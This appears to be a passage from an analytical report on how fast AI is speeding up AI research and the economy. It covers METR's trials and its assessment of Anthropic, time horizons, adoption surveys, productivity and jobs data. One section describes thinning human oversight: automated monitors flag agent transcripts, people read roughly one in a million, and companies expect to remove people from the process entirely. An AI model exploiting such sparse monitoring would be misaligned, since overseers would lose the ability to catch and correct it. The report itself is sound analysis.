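| σ | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

When σ is 1, the researcher spends as many hours as before on the AI-assisted tasks and gets ten times as much of them done. The researcher's total output would have taken 6.4 times as long to produce without AI, but it is only four times as valuable as before, because some of the added work was not worth doing when it took longer. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks".

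Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ is 1, the value of their work rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa concludes the uplift for individual researchers is plausibly above 2. This assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code, which it may not be. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the automated tests in a popular coding benchmark, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

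*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Those who adopted the new coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers already had simpler AI tools, so this is the additional gain from agents. The estimate is less certain than one from a randomized trial because the engineers chose whether to use the agents.

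Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using data from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished issues and projects did not rise significantly, and for agents the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back for changes. Chen and Stratton checked whether firms were taking on bigger issues instead of more of them, and found no sign of it.

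AI progress depends on chips as well as researchers' productivity, so a trial could correctly find that AI doubles researchers' output even though AI progress speeds up by less than 50%.

### Perceived and measured gains

In the first METR trial, developers' estimates of the time saved were off by about 40 percentage points. People may have become better judges since then, but survey estimates are still much higher than trial results. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. We would expect this difference from the table above, since people who think about speed tend to think about the tasks they do now.

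Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both findings could be right. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could look at published work by two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and it was confident that both were exaggerating.

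METR (2026) also tried to estimate gains from records of AI use, using 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true uplift because the records leave out work done without AI and include many tasks that staff would not have done without it. For one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time in the sample that METR checked.

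### How the two camps read the results

An economist can find weak links in production throughout this evidence. Programmers write code faster, but reviewers fall behind, so the firm finishes hardly any more projects. Imas thinks this gap between faster coding and finished projects is partly temporary, because firms have to train people and reorganise before a new technology raises productivity, which can even fall in the meantime. On that view, small gains today don't rule out much larger ones later, but the delay depends on how fast organisations change as well as how fast AI improves.

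Alignment researchers pay more attention to the trend, from a slowdown in early 2025 to the 1.8-fold gain between two models in 2026, but many of them are cautious about the current size of the speedup. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay by one of them, estimates that many engineering and research tasks now take 3 to 10 times less of people's time, but that others have sped up far less and that people have moved towards lower-value work. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that it was unclear what the number meant. The essay says that a gain equivalent to every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

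Economists and alignment researchers could both accept all of these measurements and keep their forecasts, because the experiments measure people working with AI, while the forecasts depend on what happens as AI replaces those people. If AI does its share of a job instantly, a person becomes 2.5 times as fast when that share is 60%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. A twofold speedup today would be equally consistent with AI taking three years or thirty to learn the remaining tasks.

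Trials also test existing models in existing jobs. METR's staff once spent two hours pretending to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours, which may help them plan but can't measure what such an AI would do. Trials that time one task at a time also miss new ways of working. In METR's transcripts, the person who saved the most time ran more than two agents at once on average, while the other six mostly used one. Testing a new way of organising research would mean randomising whole teams for months. No AI company has published such a trial, so evidence on company-wide acceleration, including METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has to come from observation.

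## Observations from inside AI companies

AI companies hold the best data on whether AI is speeding up AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists productivity metrics and records of code changes among the most informative evidence, but companies share almost none of it. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine a large part of its own evidence.

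### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

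Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access.

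| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A sceptic looking only at the index could reasonably conclude that progress had hardly accelerated.

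Someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 80% of the old pace and everything else adds 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

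Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and its reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it.

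### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause.

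Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. It was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

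METR had been harsher about the February report, which relied heavily on a small staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

Anthropic first wrote in its IPO filing that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by a well-informed company. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

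### How much of the research AI does

Another approach is to assess automation separately for each type of work. Favaro and Wright's 2026 catalogue divides Anthropic's research work into 378 categories and rates how far AI has automated each one. In principle, a list this detailed could show where the weak links are.

Anthropic's published totals, collected in a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, are less informative about weak links. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rates AI involvement in its work on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). More than 90% of the work is at or above level 3, at which AI does large chunks under close human direction. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic now merges.

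Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends the trend in these figures and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI's share of the work does not translate directly into research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that it does not lead, so the true effect could be larger. However, companies may need more and more automation just to keep up the present pace as ideas get harder to find, according to the review of AGI forecasting.

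OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday as of November 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August. The two ratios are similar, but OpenAI's covers only its researchers. Both measure how long agents run, not how much they achieve, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that produces a discovery.

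In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators check such figures. The figures would be much easier to compare if companies used the same definitions.

### Time horizons

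METR's time horizons don't depend on a company's description of its own work. They have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours at the usual 50% success rate, but only a little over one hour at 80%. A long time horizon therefore does not mean that anyone can safely leave the model alone for that long.

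METR is now running out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days from February, it would have passed 50 hours by late November, but the longest task in METR's tests took people 18.5 hours. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the relevant capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself.

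The switch from seven months to 131 days is an acceleration by a factor of about 1.6. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, including time horizons, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration began well before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's research, so one good idea can make a trend steeper without AI speeding up AI research.

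### One-time gain or self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion holds chips and staff fixed and excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate. Anthropic's staff and chips were both growing, so METR's result can't meet this definition, whatever the true pace is. The result can still help show whether AI's contribution is growing.

The idea production function implies that a one-time gain in research effort raises growth only temporarily. Suppose AI doubles research effort once and never gets better at research. Progress doubles at first, but the company then uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, and growth falls back towards its old rate. The table assumes λ is 1 and human research effort grows at 0.86 a year, the rate Tadepalli uses for staff.

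| | At first | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, if AI doubles research effort only once | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AI's multiplier on effort needed to keep the pace at 2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 11 |

A company whose software progress stays at twice the old pace for two years must therefore be getting more and more help from AI, or from something else that is growing unusually fast. One year of data is too short to show whether that help is growing. In the same model, a one-time tripling of research effort in October 2025 would have produced an average of 1.9 times the old pace over the following year, the same as METR's main estimate, even though the pace would have fallen to 1.4 times by the end.

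Some evidence points against a one-time gain. METR thinks AI's contribution grew during the year, accounting for a much smaller share of the acceleration in late 2025 than in October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Both judgements rely partly on redacted evidence.

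If the acceleration compounds, Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is a much stronger claim than METR's because it requires the pace to keep rising. METR's findings would fit equally well with a pace that doubled and then stayed constant.

### More chips and more staff

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast. Models improve because companies use more training compute and find better software. If each used to account for half of the progress and only software has sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

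If researchers and experiments are equally important for finding better software, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, and the company runs no more experiments than it otherwise would, then researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of software progress, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because the rate at which ideas get harder to find has increased.

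In informal polls using emoji reactions, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR rightly treats this as very loose evidence, given how badly people have judged their own speed in randomised trials.

A smaller gain would be enough if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that this does not rule out faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

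software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

When AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to triple its research compute. Software progress then triples, whereas with fixed compute it would take a ninefold gain in researcher productivity to triple it. By this formula, AI accounts for 55% of the speedup and the extra compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

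The split depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips. Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same, which is probably wrong, because at some point a company has to take chips away from training or from customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI accounts for a larger share. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

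It is fair to give AI credit for the past year's extra chips too, since Anthropic would have had less use for them without AI. But an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not have that extra compute. In the example, a threefold gain in labour would then speed up software progress by a factor of only 3^0.55 = 1.8, and overall progress by a factor of 1.4. Tadepalli's argument therefore weakens the case for an explosion in software alone much more than the case for rapid progress at a company that can keep buying chips.

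Hiring may also have contributed. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### Well-specified tasks and the rest of research

AI companies can train models on tasks with gradable results, so we expect benchmark scores to rise faster than other abilities improve. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and further improvement hardly shows. METR is uncertain how its estimate relates to broader real-world ability.

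One researcher said in an interview that coding up an idea once took a day or two, so the team skipped some experiments. With AI's help, the team now tests far more ideas. This is a gain, but it makes choosing between ideas more important, and no benchmark in the index directly measures skill at this. According to METR, AI working on its own cannot yet produce major advances in the core of model training, although researchers mentioned "signs of life".

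Economists forecast growth for the whole economy, and even a perfect measure of AI research would cover only one industry. An AI company can reorganize its work around AI much faster than a hospital can, and its main product is software.

### Reasons for doubt and for trust

Anthropic has incentives both to emphasize and to play down the acceleration of its research. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe that its research is accelerating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that case. But admitting that the pace had doubled meant crossing a threshold in the company's own safety policy. METR could compare only one statement with private data, the August report's "not yet by a factor of 2", and that statement made the acceleration sound smaller than the private version did.

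METR has interests too, because although it took no payment from Anthropic, it needs the company's cooperation for future work. It acknowledges that it could lose access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

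Even so, METR is unlikely to exaggerate what AI can do, since it ran the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People are more credible witnesses when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they already thought. METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It seems reasonable to accept that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, to treat "twice as fast" as a rough central estimate, and to put much less weight on the 80% figure. Forecasts that rely on such evidence, including the AI Futures Project's, share its uncertainty.

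### What people still do

Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. AI does most of the work. People also no longer do most of the reviewing, at least of agents' moment-to-moment actions. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, or at most one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors send between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

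People still make most of the decisions. They choose the broad research directions, and senior staff approve steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% of work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions too. Their evidence doesn't show this, because leading a research project is very different from authorising a release. They do describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little besides the overall direction.

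An economist would recognise these remaining human jobs as weak links. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing the wait would let each session finish up to five times sooner. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to take people out of the process, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to be able to do so completely in 2027 or 2028. Whether research as a whole would speed up as much depends on how many of those responses were improving the work.

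## Data on adoption, productivity and jobs

An AI company can reorganise its work around its own product within months, but most other organisations have taken decades to do this with a major new technology. For this reason, many economists expect growth to stay moderate even if AI capabilities improve extremely fast. They use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from invention to routine use. Statistical offices and central banks already collect much of the data needed to measure how widely AI has spread.

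### Electric motors and computers

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through rotating shafts and belts. Engineers had electric dynamos by the 1870s, but American factories needed nearly half a century to make full use of them, as DeLong recounts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, drawing on work by the economic historian Paul David. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, but this often meant constructing a new building and retraining the staff.

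Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity data, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the late 1990s. AI Frontiers puts the full transition at about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs, like the letter J. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. The firm sells 5% less with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five are producing something valuable that the accounts leave out. When they finish, sales and measured productivity might rise to 10% above their old levels.

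The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology after a few years of flat productivity. But productivity would also stay flat if the technology were never going to raise it, so the theory needs a date by which the gains should appear.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their paper "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did, not that it will be unimportant. Narayanan's slides on the subject divide the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Next, early adopters use the products to do familiar things more easily, like making a simple app. Finally, people change how they live and work, perhaps by having software made for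 each user.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool diffuses when law firms adopt it in large numbers. Benchmark scores measure only the model, not whether the tool is reliable enough for a lawyer to depend on in a case or whether the firm will stop billing for the hours the tool saves.

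According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor regard most generative AI advances so far as inventions, with diffusion still far off. This view fits hospitals and law firms much better than software companies, where AI agents already write a great deal of the code.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

To explain why they expect growth of only about 4 to 5% a year despite an explosion in AI capabilities, Moll and Imas borrow a phrase that Milton Friedman used about monetary policy and say that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". Their claim covers the next 10 to 15 years, not 2080 or 2100. (Moll has also bet on it, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).) In their view, double-digit growth requires five things:

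1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, instead of moving their money to messy jobs, human services or goods that depend on scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy too much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

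The condition about spending applies the weak-link argument to consumer demand. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that people whose basic needs are met will spend more on "relational" goods, whose value depends on a person having provided them. Imas compares this shift to the one that moved 40% of American workers off farms. If people spend most of their income on relational goods, factories full of robots will add little to growth.

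The conditions about buyers and cyberattacks seem less of an obstacle over a decade. If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, the owners can spend or invest it, and both add to demand. Firms could still hold back for a few years if they doubted they would find customers. Cyberattacks that destroy the same share of output every year make the economy smaller but do not slow its growth, so they would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down.

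AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that patents per US researcher showed no obvious upturn and that drug approvals took as long as before. These figures lag by years, and progress varies widely between fields. Four months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, a field that doesn't need laboratories or regulatory approval.

Moll and Imas say that all five assumptions must hold, but a short burst of growth doesn't require all five. They cite the extreme Anthropic scenario as a case of double-digit growth, yet Korinek and colleagues get 15.4% growth in that scenario with almost no help from faster research and with AI doing only 30% of tasks. Explosive research progress matters more for sustaining such growth.

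Listing five conditions for an outcome can also make it look less likely than it is. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But AI that could quickly automate most of the economy could very probably automate research as well, so the conditions are not independent. The more strongly they are correlated, the closer the chance of all five holding gets to 70%.

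### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% were using it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

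The share of businesses that reported using AI on the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the October release down by firm size. Other sources give much higher figures. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, a figure apparently based on customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

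| Group | Date | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US businesses with employees | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| of these, with 20–49 employees | October 2026 | 23.8% |
| of these, with 100–249 employees | October 2026 | 33.5% |
| of these, with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Businesses in the St. Louis Fed's data | September 2026 | more than 50% |
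| Firms in the four-country executive survey | early 2026 | 69% |

The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing business and a bank as one firm each, so its average adoption rate understates how much of the economy has access to AI. Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new software, so its data may overstate adoption.

AI Frontiers suggested watching whether AI spreads into heavily regulated industries. In health care and social assistance, use rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same eleven months, faster than in the economy as a whole. This suggests that regulation doesn't keep AI out of medicine altogether, but a clinic counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft letters, which needs no medical regulator's approval.

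New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If the Census figure follows such a curve at its present pace, half of US businesses will use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033, roughly six and ten years after the release of ChatGPT. That would be much faster than the spread of electricity or computers, but most firms still wouldn't be using AI by 2027.

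These figures also don't measure how much work AI does at each firm. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI regularly, but they average only 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, similarly call adoption at US firms widespread but shallow. If everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and got 30% more done in that time, total output would rise by 1.1%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss amid normal economic fluctuations.

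### Spending on AI

Building data centres adds to GDP long before anyone uses them, so GDP growth during an investment boom is poor evidence that AI is making people more productive. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom.

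Furman nevertheless estimates that the building boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. When a company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but GDP doesn't change because the $100 import is subtracted. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which also accounts for higher interest rates discouraging other investment. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes extra spending by shareholders, who became richer as share prices rose with the boom.

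An earlier calculation by Furman gave many people a different impression. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that growth in early 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in information technology. That figure removes the investment from GDP but still subtracts the imports that went with it. It also doesn't account for how the money and workers would otherwise have been used, so it greatly overstates how much the economy depended on data centres.

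Both the 0.3% and the 0.6% are increases in the level of GDP over about two years, and they come almost entirely from demand. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains. If the boom and share prices both collapsed, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point the following year, which would not be a recession. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but warns that disorder in financial markets could make the slowdown worse.

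Computing capacity is growing far faster than the economy. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents on all chips sold so far had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a pace it expects to slow. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026. Computing capacity is an input, and how much it adds to output depends on how people use it.

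### Productivity

Fortune (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that US output per hour grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the past decade. Brynjolfsson believes that firms are moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", though confirming this would take a few more periods of strong growth. Imas changed position in March 2026, after the official figures were revised sharply upward, and now also sees signs of gains from AI.

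Others attribute the increase in output per hour to firms buying more equipment or working their staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that tries to remove both effects. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by about 2.5%, but this adjusted TFP grew by 0.07%.

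That doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. The San Francisco measure is volatile, and under the J-curve, TFP should look too low while firms are reorganising. Any gains from AI would also have to come through the industries that use it. In a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) compare three groups of industries. Productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in the least exposed, such as construction. But it also did so before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened.

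This comparison is better evidence than the national average, which rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to AI. The timing supports the same conclusion. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also from the Federal Reserve, find that the productivity pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. Furman thinks the gains from AI have started but calls the signs "debatable and not large". AI's contribution so far has probably been small, and anything above a percentage point a year would be hard to reconcile with how little most people use AI.

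Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey report that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which is close to the lower end of the OECD's forecast for output per worker. The accuracy of their forecasts depends on how well they can guess what AI will be able to do by 2029.

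AI companies' sales are a more direct measure of what customers think AI is worth. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But software is only about 2% of the US economy, so the growth in AI sales has hardly affected total US output yet.

### Jobs

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers with those from two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

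| Effect of AI on the firm's employment | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The answers barely changed, and they were similar for small and large firms. The information sector, which includes software publishing, was the only one where fewer than 92% of firms reported no change. The survey does not measure how many jobs each firm added or cut, so the near-balance between increases and decreases does not show that the net effect on jobs was zero. It also predates much of the spread of AI agents during 2026.

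National averages could hide losses in particular groups. Brynjolfsson's earlier research, as Fortune describes it, found that AI was disproportionately hurting workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations. Soto and colleagues cite other early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people instead of laying anyone off. This could do lasting harm, because junior staff learn on the job how to do senior work. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but find the overall effect small and mixed.

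These data don't resemble the extreme Anthropic scenario, in which nearly a fifth of people from cognitive jobs are unemployed by 2030. But most of the automation in that scenario comes in the last year or two, so the labour market would look fairly normal in 2026 under it too. The jobs data are therefore much better evidence against the claim that AI is already replacing office workers on a large scale than against a forecast that it soon will.

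### Why AI might spread faster

Past technologies needed equipment that firms did not yet have. To use electricity, a factory had to buy motors and connect to a power station, whereas a firm with computers and an internet connection can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. Existing customers also get improvements automatically. This is probably why adoption is faster than it was for past technologies, but it helps mainly with access, which was only part of the delay, since the factories that took decades to benefit from electricity often already had it.

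AI may also help with the reorganisation. Soto and colleagues point out that extending AI from a single task to a whole workflow requires costly integration with each firm's systems. AI agents can write the integration software, move old records and train staff. AI Frontiers adds that AI could do compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals, which electricity and steam could not do.

How much AI can speed up its own adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital would take 20 years to reorganise around AI, with ten years for technical work and ten for changes in law, liability and professional habits. AI that did all the technical work instantly would still leave a ten-year wait. A new hospital designed around AI could avoid some of that wait, as new factories did with electricity, but it would face the same laws.

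Alignment researchers' stronger reply is that AI can transform its own industry first. The few companies that do frontier AI research build the technology themselves, employ people who like using it, and need nobody's permission to automate their own work. If AI speeds up AI research, capability growth does not depend on how quickly other industries adopt AI.

The reply needs a further step for economic output, because an AI company's sales depend on customers. Suppose that AI agents now produce 0.1% of GDP and that the value of their work grows 4.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch's estimate of capacity. They would produce 0.5% of GDP after one year, 2% after two and almost 10% after three. Growth would look ordinary until the third year. But keeping up this pace would require other firms to find uses for the agents as valuable as the first ones, which AI companies cannot arrange on their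 own. Alternatively, AI could bypass existing firms by starting new ones or by designing and running factories.

### What GDP misses

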